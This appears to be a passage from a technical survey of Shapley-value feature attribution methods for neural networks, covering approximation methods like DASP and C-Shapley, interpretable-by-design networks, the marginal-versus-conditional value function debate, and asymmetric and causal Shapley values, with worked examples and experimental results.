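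The next table compares the methods on this network. The last column is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference from the exact values.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale, Deep SHAP | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0.624 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0.527 |
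| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | 1.333 | 0.667 | −1 | 1 | 0.136 |
| DASP | 1.415 | 0.866 | −1.153 | 1.13 | 0.051 |
| DASP with the gap split equally | 1.372 | 0.823 | −1.195 | 1 | 0.028 |

### Where DASP goes wrong

All of DASP's error in this example comes from the Gaussian assumption. With feature 1 left out, a coalition of size 1 has a total of either 1 or −2, and a Gaussian approximates a two-point distribution poorly. Sums of many small contributions fit the assumption better, but a few dominant features can make the fit worse. Deeper in the network, the method also treats the outputs of rectifiers and max pooling as Gaussian.

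DASP makes another error in larger networks that does not occur with a single unit. All the units in the first layer respond to the same coalition, so their values tend to move together, but the variance rule treats them as independent. Suppose two units always have the same value, with variance 1. Their difference has variance 0 and their sum has variance 4, but DASP calculates 2 for both. This does not change the means of weighted sums, but the next rectifier's mean output depends on the variance, so the error affects the attributions. Chen, Covert and colleagues identify this independence assumption as the source of DASP's bias.

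Skipping coalition sizes also reduces accuracy. Using only sizes 0 and 2 in the example would give 1.5, 1 and −1. Including every size removes this error, but no further computation can reduce the error that remains. DASP gives the same answer every time, and Ancona and colleagues offer no bound on its error. They hoped better probabilistic methods would eventually provide one.

### The three experiments

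Ancona and colleagues compared DASP with Integrated Gradients, both DeepLIFT rules, occlusion, sampling, and KernelSHAP without its lasso penalty. They measured RMSE and Spearman rank correlation, which shows how well a method orders the features by importance. They counted each DASP evaluation twice because propagating variances takes extra computation.

Only the Parkinson's network, with 18 features, was small enough for exact Shapley values to be computed. DASP's estimates were closer to those values than the estimates from the backward-pass methods and occlusion, even when DASP used only a few coalition sizes.

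The DNA network's task was to detect short patterns such as GATAA in sequences of 200 letters. It had two convolutional layers, average pooling and one fully connected layer. Exact values could not be computed over 2^200 coalitions, so the reference values came from about 800,000 rounds of sampling for each of 50 sequences, which took about 45 minutes. The best backward-pass method was a mixture of DeepLIFT's rules that its designers had recommended for this task, and only DASP and the sampling-based methods did better.

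The network for handwritten digits was LeNet-5, which has two convolutional layers, each followed by max pooling, and three fully connected layers. Computing the reference values for 50 images of 784 pixels each took 6 million evaluations and about four hours. DASP was again clearly more accurate than the other fast methods. Occlusion exaggerated the importance of some areas of the image and understated that of others, and the backward-pass methods produced noisier maps.

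In all three experiments, sampling and KernelSHAP needed "significantly more" evaluations to match DASP, according to Ancona and colleagues. Their graph shows the crossover, which must occur because sampling error keeps shrinking as the number of samples grows, while DASP's error does not. In the three-feature network, sampling's typical error for feature 1 falls below DASP's 0.081 after about 85 random orders. DASP is therefore useful when there is enough compute for more than a single backward pass but not enough for sampling to converge.

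KernelSHAP did worse than plain sampling on the digits. A shortage of samples seems a more likely cause than KernelSHAP's assumption of linearity, which Ancona and colleagues suspect hurts it on complex models. The regression gives exact Shapley values for any model when it includes every coalition, but with 784 scores to fit and their sum fixed, it has no unique solution until it has at least 783 coalitions.

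Ancona and colleagues' experiments remain the main evidence for DASP, since later comparisons have tended to leave it out. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026), which computes provable bounds for networks, cites DASP but mainly uses KernelSHAP and newer estimators for comparison. DASP may be left out partly because it handles fewer kinds of layer than DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP. The original paper gives rules for affine layers, rectifiers and max pooling.

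### Nearby words and connected pixels

Another way to reduce the computation is to assume that most features do not interact. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, applied this assumption to text and images, where a feature's position helps indicate which others it interacts with. Their example is a line from a film review: "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The word "not" expresses little sentiment alone but reverses the meaning of "heartwarming". Words far from "not" usually have little effect on its importance.

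L-Shapley (local Shapley) applies the Shapley formula to a feature and its neighbors within k steps, treating all other features as absent. Scoring every word in a text of n words takes 4^k × n model evaluations, so the number of evaluations grows linearly with the length of the text but exponentially with the size of the neighborhood.

The method fails when distant features interact. Suppose the three features of the small network are words in a row and k = 1. Feature 2 neighbors both of the others, so its score is exact. Features 1 and 3 never appear in the same coalition when L-Shapley scores either of them, so they get 2 and −0.5 instead of 1.333 and −1.167. The scores sum to 2.33, although the prediction is 1.

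C-Shapley, short for connected Shapley, also leaves out coalitions with gaps, such as "It not heartwarming", which hardly ever occur in real text. For each word it considers only unbroken runs of words that contain it. If a run has u words, the word's marginal contribution to it has weight

2 / [u(u + 1)(u + 2)]

This weight follows from the random orders. If separate runs affect the output independently, the value of a coalition is the sum of the values of its runs, and a word's contribution depends only on the run it completes when it arrives. To complete a particular run, the word must come after the other u − 1 words of the run and before the two words bordering the run. Of the (u + 2)! orders of these u + 2 words, (u − 1)! × 2! satisfy this, and the ratio is the weight above. In 1977, Roger Myerson derived a version of the Shapley value for players on a graph under the same assumption,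 and C-Shapley with an unlimited neighborhood is equal to it.

Chen, Song and colleagues prove error bounds for both methods. Let ε be the largest statistical dependence that remains between a feature and those outside its neighborhood once some of the nearby features are known, whether or not the model's output is also known. The expected error is at most 4ε for L-Shapley. It is at most 6ε for C-Shapley if the same limit also holds for features not connected to a run. Analysts rarely know ε. The bounds also assume that v(S) uses the true conditional probabilities, but the experiments replaced absent words with padding and absent pixels with an average brightness.

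In those experiments, each method had a budget of four model evaluations per feature. The measure was how far masking the highest-scoring words lowered the model's confidence in its original answer. L-Shapley did best on film reviews, and both L-Shapley and C-Shapley beat the alternatives on news articles. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, C-Shapley won by a wide margin and L-Shapley did poorly, probably because that model, a recurrent network, responded to longer phrases. C-Shapley also did best on two image datasets, where L-Shapley was left out because it would have needed nearly 16,000 evaluations per image.

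A large fall in confidence shows that a method found influential words, so the results support using these methods to find important features. They provide little evidence that the scores are close to the Shapley values, which might themselves do less well on this test.

### Networks designed to be explained

*Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) changed the model instead of the method of explaining it. Its networks, called ShapNets, consist of small modules that each take usually two to four features. A module with two inputs has four coalitions, so it can compute its exact Shapley values every time it runs.

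A Shallow ShapNet adds up the outputs of many such modules. By linearity, a feature's Shapley value for the whole network is the sum of its values in the modules, so the explanation is exact and is computed along with the prediction. However, the model cannot represent an interaction among more features than one module takes. The three-feature network has an interaction among all three inputs, so no sum of two-input modules could reproduce it.

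A Deep ShapNet allows wider interactions by passing attributions from one layer to the next as its internal values. Each feature keeps its own place from layer to layer, and the last layer's attributions sum to the output. A feature at its reference value still gets zero attribution. But as with Deep SHAP, the attributions are no longer guaranteed to be Shapley values, because exact values for each part do not combine into exact values for the whole.

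Wang and colleagues measured approximation error on small datasets, using the total absolute error scaled by the number of features and the size of the output. On a yeast protein dataset, the attributions built into Deep ShapNets had an error of 0.050, while Deep SHAP's attributions for the same models had an error of 0.307. On breast cancer data, the errors were 0.017 and 0.120. KernelSHAP with its default number of samples was more accurate than both methods, with errors of 0 on the yeast data and 0.004 on the breast cancer data, but it was about 29 times slower than the built-in attributions in a timing test.

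Because the attributions are part of the network, training can also shape them. Wang and colleagues added a penalty on large attributions to the breast cancer model. The sparsity of its attributions, a measure of how many are close to zero, rose from 0.21 to 0.84, while its accuracy stayed at 96.0%.

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) later compared ShapNets with their own design, *HarsanyiNet*. Each unit in a HarsanyiNet is active only if every feature in a particular set is present, much like the elementary games used to prove Shapley's theorem. The unit's effect on the output can therefore be split equally among the features in its set, and adding up each feature's shares gives its exact Shapley value in a single run of the network. The number of units limits how many interactions the network can represent, but an interaction can involve any number of features.

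For the image datasets, they picked 12 locations in each picture and held the rest fixed so they could calculate exact Shapley values. The errors in this table are RMSEs.

| Dataset | Measure | Shallow ShapNet | Deep ShapNet | HarsanyiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Accuracy | 40.2% | 93.9% | 99.2% |
| | Attribution error | below 0.000001 | 0.891 | below 0.000001 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Accuracy | 20.5% | 73.5% | 89.3% |
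| | Attribution error | below 0.000001 | 0.409 | below 0.000001 |
| Census (income) | Accuracy | 84.1% | 84.7% | 84.6% |
| | Attribution error | below 0.000001 | 0.412 | below 0.000001 |

The restriction to small modules barely hurt performance on the census data, which has 12 features, but it made the Shallow ShapNet useless as a classifier on images. The comparison may understate the accuracy of Deep ShapNets, since Wang and colleagues had reported 99.5% on MNIST and 82.1% on CIFAR-10. Chen, Lou and colleagues used the released code and kept the best of ten training runs, but they do not explain the difference. They also ran Deep SHAP on HarsanyiNets trained on three tabular datasets, where its errors ranged from 0.70 to 1.31.

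## 2019 to 2020: the dispute over how to remove a feature

The fast methods for deep networks mostly used a fixed value for an absent feature. SHAP averages over many values, but Lundberg and Lee had defined it with conditional averages and computed it with marginal ones, and in 2019 researchers began to argue over which was right. The two value functions differ only in where the absent values come from:

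marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S]

The marginal version draws replacement values for the removed features from all the data, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that share the known feature values. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold".

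### Season, temperature and bike rentals

Suppose a model predicts a city's daily bike rentals. Feature X1 is the season, coded as a number that rises toward midsummer, and X2 is the temperature. Rentals and both features are measured as differences from their means. Season influences temperature, and the expected temperature in a given season is E[X2 | x1] = 0.5 x1. The model is f = 10 x2, so it does not use season.

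On the day in question, x1 = 2 and x2 = 3. The model predicts 30 rentals above average, and the baseline is 0.

| Coalition S | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| season | 0 | 10 |
| temperature | 30 | 30 |
| both | 30 | 30 |

The columns differ only when season is known and temperature is not. The marginal version draws temperatures from the whole year, where the mean is 0. The conditional version draws them from days with x1 = 2, where the mean is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the expected prediction is 10.

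With two features, there are two orders to average over. The marginal values are (0 + 0)/2 = 0 for season and (30 + 30)/2 = 30 for temperature. The conditional values are (10 + 0)/2 = 5 for season and (30 + 20)/2 = 25 for temperature. Both pairs sum to 30, but only the conditional pair gives credit to season, which the model does not use.

### The case for conditioning

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) accepted Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They wanted v(S) to be what someone who knows only the features in S should expect the model to predict, and the conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. In the bike example, someone who knows only the season should guess 10, not 0.

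The difficulty is estimating the conditional distribution for every coalition. Aas and colleagues kept KernelSHAP's regression and tried four ways of filling in the absent features:

- The Gaussian method fits a multivariate normal distribution to the data, which gives a formula for every conditional distribution.
- The copula method keeps each feature's own distribution and uses a Gaussian model only for the dependence between features.
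- The empirical method gives each training case a weight that falls with its distance from the explained case on the known features, then takes a weighted average of the model's outputs.
- The combined method uses the empirical method for coalitions of up to three features and one of the other two for larger coalitions, where few training cases are close on every known feature.

They tested these methods on simulated data with 3 or 10 features, for which they could calculate the conditional values directly. The features followed normal or skewed distributions or, in some of the 3-feature experiments, distributions with two clusters. The models were linear regressions or ensembles of decision trees. In each experiment, they explained 1,000 predictions in ten batches, with a new training set of 2,000 cases for each batch.

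With three normally distributed features and a linear model, ordinary KernelSHAP did worse than every alternative once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. With ten skewed features and a tree ensemble, its mean absolute error was 1.182. The Gaussian method reduced this to 0.377 and the best combined method to 0.199. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees that was supposed to allow for some dependence between features, had an error of 1.181.

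The choice of method could reverse an explanation on real mortgage-default data with 28 features taken from bank accounts. For one customer, one group of features raised the predicted risk more than any other group according to the combined method, but lowered it the most according to KernelSHAP. No true values were available for comparison. In the simulations, the "true" values were defined as conditional, so the experiments show how well each method estimates conditional values, not whether conditional values are the right ones to estimate.

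Another argument for conditioning is that marginal sampling can create impossible inputs. Frye, Rowat and Feige point out that, in census data, it can combine "never married" with "husband". The model's output for such an input depends on how it extrapolates beyond its training data, which may have little to do with its behavior on real people.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) developed this objection in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The data manifold is the region where realistic inputs lie. Two models can agree everywhere on the manifold and differ elsewhere. Their conditional values are then identical, but their marginal values may differ. Someone could use this to hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature.

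To demonstrate, they trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when they switched the person's recorded sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate, but the average marginal value for sex fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks. The marginal result correctly shows that the new network no longer responds to recorded sex, but it would mislead an auditor who took it to mean that the predictions had become less biased.

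Their outlier experiment used a more independent standard of correctness. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features. In 99% of the cases, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector identified every outlier, so a correct explanation would give those five features the five largest scores. Marginal explanations failed this test about a quarter of the time with very little noise and two-thirds of the time with the most noise. Conditional explanations failed far less often. The marginal method had created new outliers by mixing values from different cases, and the detector was reacting to these inconsistencies.

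Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues also developed a way to learn conditional values for larger inputs. They hide a random set of a case's features and train a second network to predict the original model's output from the rest. Many cases look alike once some features are hidden, so the second network minimizes its squared error by predicting their average output, which is the conditional v(S). On handwritten digits, this method had a mean squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.045 for marginal sampling. The error could not reach zero because the visible pixels do not fully determine the original model's output.

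### The case for changing only the model's inputs

Janzing and colleagues, who defended the marginal average, thought that Aas and colleagues were improving the estimate of the wrong quantity.

Their argument distinguishes a real feature from the model input that records it. The temperature outdoors is a real feature, and the number in the computer is an input. The two are normally equal, but an analyst can type in another number without changing the weather. To explain a model is to explain how its inputs produce its output, so the relevant intervention is on the inputs. The marginal value function then follows in four steps:

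1. The output is Y = f(X1, …, Xn), so the inputs are its only direct causes.
2. Setting the inputs in S to x_S cuts the arrows that lead to them from the corresponding real features.
3. The real features do not change, so the other inputs still copy theirs and keep their usual joint distribution, including any correlations among themselves.
4. Averaging the output over that distribution gives E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

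The analyst does not need to know how the real features affect one another. In the bike example, entering a summer date does not change the temperature readings, so the expected prediction stays at 0. Causal Shapley values, proposed in 2020, instead use interventions like an actual change of season, which would also warm the air.

Janzing and colleagues' example of what goes wrong with conditioning has two binary features that are always equal, each being 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1. With nothing known, the expected output is 1/2. Learning x2 reveals x1, so the conditional expectation becomes x1. If x1 is already known, learning x2 adds nothing. The conditional value of the unused feature is therefore

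φ(2) = ½(x1 − 1/2) + ½(0) = x1/2 − 1/4

which is 1/4 or −1/4 and never zero. Its marginal value is zero. The null-player axiom still holds in the conditional case, because it concerns the value function v, and v does change when feature 2 joins the empty coalition. But most people who want an explanation of f would expect the axiom to apply to f.

The same example also supports the other side. The model f = x2 would make the same predictions as f = x1 on every case that can occur. Marginal values give all the credit to feature 1 for f = x1 and to feature 2 for f = x2, while conditional values split it equally in both models. Which result is better depends on whether the person asking cares about the difference between the two formulas.

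Janzing and colleagues ran numerical tests on linear models, where they took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. They ran 1,000 trials with 3 normally distributed features and 1,000 with 10, setting one coefficient to zero in the first set and three in the second. They also used smartphone motion-sensor data with 561 features, repeatedly picking four at random and predicting one from the other three. Marginal values came closer to the true contributions each time.

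This was to be expected, since a feature's true contribution under Janzing and colleagues' definition is its marginal Shapley value. Aas and colleagues likewise used their own definition as the standard in their experiments, so neither set of experiments can show which standard to use. In the bike example, the marginal values (0, 30) have an average error of 5 by Aas and colleagues' measure, and so do the conditional values (5, 25) by Janzing and colleagues' measure.

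### One theorem, many Shapley values

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, questioned the claim that Shapley's theorem makes one explanation uniquely correct, because researchers had built v from a model in several ways. They compared conditional values with Baseline Shapley, which uses a single reference input, and with Random Baseline Shapley, which averages over reference inputs drawn from a distribution. If the reference inputs are drawn from the data distribution, Random Baseline Shapley gives the marginal values.

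They showed that conditional values can depend heavily on how the analyst handles sparse data. Suppose the analyst estimates v(S) from recorded days that match the known features exactly, and no other day has the same season number or temperature as the day being explained. Either feature alone then identifies that day, so whichever comes first gets all the credit, and the bike example's attributions become (15, 15). The empirical method of Aas and colleagues avoids this by also counting nearby cases, but the analyst has to choose how near they must be. Giving every case equal weight produces the marginal values (0, 30), and giving nearly all the weight to the day being explained brings back (15, 15).

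Sundararajan and Najmi tested a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients, that used only three of its ten features. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to all seven unused features. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made the attributions of all ten features identical. Sundararajan and Najmi also reported that conditional values violate linearity, but in their example they left unused features out of some of the games they compared. When every game includes the same features, the values satisfy linearity.

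Sundararajan and Najmi preferred Baseline Shapley. They proved that, for a given reference input, it is the only method with a certain set of properties defined on the model itself. These include giving unused features zero attribution and leaving a feature's attribution unchanged when its units change, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. They regard the need to choose a reference input as useful flexibility. For example, comparing a rejected loan applicant with a reference person of the same age ensures that the explanation attributes nothing to age, which the applicant cannot change.

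They were less satisfied with averaging over a distribution, because it can give different attributions to features with the same value and the same role in the model. For example, if f = x1 + x2, both features equal 2, and their means are 1.9 and 1.5, their attributions are 0.1 and 0.5. Janzing and colleagues saw no problem with this, since the feature further from its mean moves the prediction further from the average.

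### Explaining the model or explaining the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) proposed choosing between marginal and conditional values according to the purpose. Marginal values are "true to the model" and suit someone who wants to know how a particular model works, while conditional values are "true to the data" and suit someone using the model to learn about the world.

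Their first case was a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time in that order. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much more than following the conditional one. The test was biased toward marginal values, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is exactly how much the score changes when the feature moves to its average. But it still shows why an applicant who acted on conditional values might change something that the model does not use.

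The second case used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients. Chen, Janizek and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they also credited the dropped genes. However, marginal values worked about as well with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

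Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues found similar evidence that conditional values describe the data. They trained a model to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those drugs. The average accuracy that each drug added across these models agreed with its conditional value in the original model.

Credit for unused features can also help an auditor. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, then included the index when computing conditional Shapley values. The index received credit because it was correlated with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. The same calculation could reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature it never receives. But it cannot show that the model was designed to use them, and simpler correlation checks can also find stand-ins.

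### The dispute since 2020

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of value function as a source of controversy. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat the choice as depending on what the analyst wants to know. Marginal values describe how the output responds when someone sets an input, and conditional values describe how the expected prediction changes when someone learns a feature's value. They ask researchers to state which version they used, because "Shapley value" can refer to either. Their position is the most defensible, because each side's strongest examples assume a different purpose.

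Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, rejected that compromise and argued for marginal values in general. With two features, conditional values are the average of two causal explanations, one for each direction of influence. In the bike example, putting season first gives (10, 20) and putting temperature first gives (0, 30), which average to (5, 25). Rozenfeld concluded that conditioning is unsound because it treats correlation as causation in both directions at once. By contrast, he considered impossible inputs a practical problem that better data or models could reduce. An example of such an input is a child under 16 with a driver's license.

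The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion follows only if conditional values are meant as causal effects. Learning the temperature tells an observer something about the season, even though temperature does not cause it. Rozenfeld argues more broadly that both methods have trouble with correlated features because neither uses causal information. If temperature influenced season instead and the joint distribution stayed the same, the marginal values would still be (0, 30) and the conditional values (5, 25).

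## 2019 to 2020: letting causes come before effects

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye and colleagues proposed using causal knowledge to decide the order in which features join the coalition, with causes before their effects.

Their argument starts with the symmetry axiom. When v(S) is a conditional average, two features contribute equally to every coalition if they are equally informative about the prediction, which usually means that knowing either one reveals the other. Suppose a bike-rental dataset records whether it is summer and whether the ferries are running their summer timetable, and the timetable always follows the season. Symmetry then requires the two features to receive equal attributions. But the season causes the timetable to change, so an analyst might want to give season all the credit.

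### Choosing the weights

The ordinary Shapley value gives each of the n! orders the same weight. An asymmetric Shapley value lets the analyst choose the weights, as long as none is negative and they sum to 1. With P again standing for the features that come before i,

φ(i) = the sum, over all orders, of w(order) × [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Efficiency still holds because the contributions within each order sum to v(N) − v(∅), so their weighted averages across orders do too. Linearity and the null-player property also hold within each order and therefore in the average. Symmetry generally fails when the weights are unequal. Game theorists had already studied these rules as "random-order values" or "quasivalues". Every rule in the family satisfies the three remaining axioms and a condition that rules out negative weights, so these requirements don't determine a unique set of attributions, and the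 analyst has to choose the weights and justify them.

Frye and colleagues describe two ways to weight the orders of features. Distal weights favor root causes by giving equal weight to every order in which known causes precede their effects and zero weight to all others. Proximate weights favor immediate causes by putting effects first.

In the season and temperature example, distal weights put season first, so season gets 10 − 0 = 10 and temperature gets 30 − 10 = 20. Proximate weights put temperature first, so season gets 0 and temperature gets 30. The distal scores can naturally be read as crediting season with the 1 degree above the annual mean that is expected at that time of year, and temperature with the other 2 degrees.

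With a marginal value function, season would add 0 and temperature 30 in either order, so reordering would change nothing in this example. Frye and colleagues therefore use the conditional value function throughout.

The choice of weights can matter even more on real data. Jullum and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, explained a bike-rental model with seven features, placing the long-term trend first, two season variables next and four weather variables last. This ordering allows only 20 of the 128 coalitions. Under it, the main season variable got large attributions and temperature got almost none, whereas the symmetric versions gave temperature much more and season little.

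### Sex and income in the census data

For their main experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict from 12 features whether a person earned more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, which included education, marital status, relationship, occupation and weekly hours. This left 4! × 8! = 967,680 of the 479 million possible orders, which they weighted equally.

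They explained the probability that the network gave to each person's true income class, then averaged the attributions over the test data. These averages divide up the network's accuracy, measured as how often it would be right if it drew each answer at random from its predicted probabilities. The network was 85% accurate by the usual measure, which takes the more probable class. Always guessing the lower income class would have been right 76% of the time, which limited how much accuracy the features could add.

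Marginal Shapley values attributed more to marital status than to relationship. Conditional values gave the two equal attributions because they are closely correlated. Both methods gave sex a fairly small attribution. When the four causal ancestors came first in the ordering, sex got the largest attribution of all, about 3% of the accuracy. Frye and colleagues explain that sex is a strong predictor of income by itself because it predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and hours well.

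That finding concerns prediction. The ordering credits sex with all the information sex provides about the later features, whether sex or the sampling method caused the differences in those features.

### Testing for unfair discrimination

Some effects of a sensitive attribute may be acceptable. If women apply more often to competitive university departments, they will be admitted at a lower rate overall even if each department ignores gender. Fairness researchers who accept this route from gender to admission call department a resolving variable, and call any influence through other routes unresolved discrimination. To test for it, Frye and colleagues put department before gender in the ordering, so gender gets credit only for what it adds once department is known.

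They generated two synthetic datasets. In both, 80% of women and 20% of men applied to the more competitive department. In the fair dataset, admission depended only on department and a test score, and the university admitted 62% of men and 38% of women. Department choice accounts for the whole gap: if the departments admit about 70% and 30% of their applicants, the rate for men is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62%. (The paper's printed formula has the sign of the department term reversed, which would favor women.)

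In the unfair dataset, a referral also improved an applicant's chances, and two-thirds of men had one compared with one-third of women. Referrals were not an input to the networks. Admission rates were 64% for men and 36% for women, so the overall rates hardly distinguished the two datasets. Symmetric Shapley values could not show which dataset was unfair either, because they generally give gender some credit in both. When department came before gender in the ordering, gender's attribution was approximately zero in the fair dataset and clearly above zero in the unfair one.

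The test worked on data that suited it, but in real admissions an unrecorded trait such as ambition might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Men and women within one department could then differ in ambition, and gender would get credit even if nobody had discriminated. The analyst also has to decide whether department is an acceptable route for gender to affect admission, because the calculation cannot determine that.

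### Time series and feature selection

Time-series features have a known order, so ordering them takes no causal research. Frye and colleagues trained a recurrent network to detect epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps, with 98.3% accuracy. If the steps must be added in chronological order, only one ordering is possible, so an explanation needs only 179 coalition values.

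The asymmetric values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values stayed within a factor of ten across the whole recording. The later steps therefore added little once the network had the first 25. Each recording is an arbitrary second of continuous activity, so its start has no special significance. The ordinary values were also marginal and the asymmetric ones conditional, so asymmetry alone may not account for the difference.

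The same calculation can help an analyst decide which features to drop. If the features in a set U all come before those in a set V, the attributions of the features in V sum to v(N) − v(U), the accuracy the model loses when V is unknown. For a model that predicts as well as possible, a new model trained only on U would lose the same amount. To check this, Frye and colleagues trained separate networks on the recording up to each time step, with five trials per step. Their accuracy closely followed the running total of the asymmetric values, so the values from the original network provided a good estimate of that accuracy without retraining.

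### Hidden common causes and links of zero strength

Heskes and colleagues shared the aim of using causal knowledge but objected that asymmetric values still rely on observation. Their example is a model that takes obesity and sleep apnea as inputs to predict hours of sleep but uses only apnea. Suppose a genetic predisposition causes both conditions and neither affects the other. Since neither comes first, the method averages over both orders, and obesity gets credit because apnea is more likely in people with obesity. Yet changing a person's weight would not change the prediction. Some credit for obesity would make sense if the two conditions affected each other, but asymmetric values give the same attributions in both cases.

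They also object that a causal arrow can change the attributions even when the effect it represents has zero strength. Consider a model of two binary features that outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1 (the XOR function). The features are independent, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the prediction to explain is 1. The expected output is 1/2 when at most one feature is known and 1 when both are known, so whichever feature comes second gets 1/2. Averaging over both orders gives (1/4, 1/4). If the analyst draws a causal arrow from feature 1 to feature 2, only one order remains and the values become (0, 1/2), even if the effect has zero strength and the data are unchanged.

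Heskes and colleagues found the same jump in simulations, which they ran 100 times for each link strength with networks trained on 100 cases. Deciding whether to include a weak link that may not exist can therefore change the attributions greatly. The values (0, 1/2) correctly show that feature 1 reveals nothing before feature 2 is known, but a link of zero strength is a poor reason to ask only what feature 1 reveals at that point.

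Equal weights on the permitted orders can also let a redundant effect change the attributions of other features. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, correctly write that the redundant effect gets zero under this method, but they also write that it leaves the other attributions unchanged. Take a model that outputs 1 only if A and B are both 1, with each an independent coin flip, and explain the case where both are 1. Whichever comes first adds 1/4 and the other adds 1/2, so each gets 3/8. Now add C, an exact copy of B that B causes. The permitted orders are ABC, BAC and BCA, and B precedes A in two of them, so A's attribution rises to 5/12 and B's falls to 1/3. The analyst can avoid this by choosing weights that keep A as likely to precede B as to follow it.

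The method also behaves differently when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, compare two causal chains, using attributions for the outcome itself. If X affects M and M affects the outcome, X comes first and gets credit for the information it gives about the outcome. If the outcome affects M and M affects X, M comes first and X gets zero, even if X predicts the outcome well by itself. For example, if the outcome is an infection that causes inflammation, and the inflammation causes fever, fever gets zero attribution.

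### How little causal knowledge it needs

The strongest practical argument for asymmetric values is that they work with partial causal knowledge. An analyst who knows only that one feature causes the others can put it first and average over every order of the rest. With no causal knowledge, every order gets equal weight and the result is the ordinary Shapley value. Frye and colleagues warn that a wrong causal assumption would cancel the benefit, and they recommend having an expert check each assumption. Heskes and colleagues accept that putting causes first may be preferable when events have a clear order in time.

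In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) studied relapse-free survival in 845 people with colorectal cancer. They assumed that genes affect the stage of the disease but left open how genes relate to age, sex and tumor site. Causal Shapley values would require them to say whether correlations between genes and these features came from common causes or mutual influence, which clinicians often do not know.

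They measured accuracy with the C-index, the share of pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly, where 0.5 is chance. Their best model scored 0.754. Leaving out the genes and refitting lowered this only to 0.731, which could suggest that genes hardly matter. Dividing up the 0.254 above chance gives a different impression:

| | Symmetric | Genes before disease stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
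| Disease stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |

The increase for genes depends on the assumed order, so it cannot confirm that the order is correct. Age lost half its share even though the assumed order did not place it before or after the genes. This may be partly because requiring genes to precede disease stage also puts them before age in more than half of the permitted orders. Van de Wiel and colleagues caution against reading the scores as causal effects without further assumptions.

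Restricting the orders can also make computation easier, although KernelSHAP's regression no longer applies because a coalition's weight now depends on which feature is being scored. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) shortens the calculation by grouping orders that put the same features before feature i, as the ordinary formula does. On a simplified version of Child, a standard test network of medical variables, this reduced 741 billion permitted orders to an average of about 2,003 groups per feature, and finding all the groups took less than a second. Sampling 1,000 orders instead gave an average error of about 8%.

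The exact algorithm requires a tree-shaped causal graph, where each feature has at most one direct cause. In the simplest such graph, one feature causes all the others, which are otherwise unrelated. Since the cause is always added first, the remaining features are independent given its value. Companeetz and colleagues prove that this independence makes exact asymmetric values computable in polynomial time for models such as decision trees, while no polynomial-time method is expected for ordinary conditional Shapley values on the same data.

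## 2020: causal Shapley values and the effects of intervention

Asymmetric values use causal knowledge to choose the orders in which features join a coalition. Heskes and colleagues kept every order and put the causal knowledge into the value function instead:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Here v(S) is the model's average output when an outside intervention sets the features in S to their actual values and the other features respond as they would in the real world. Causal Shapley values are the Shapley values of this v. In the bike-rental example, setting the season changes the likely temperatures, but setting the temperature doesn't change the season.

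Janzing and colleagues had also used the do-operator, but they applied it to the numbers entered into the model, which leads to marginal values. In a master's thesis on the new method, *Causal Shapley values for interpretable machine learning*, Sijben (2020) instead asks how the real-world features affect the model's output, including through other features. Heskes and colleagues called their version "causal" because "interventional" already referred to Janzing's.

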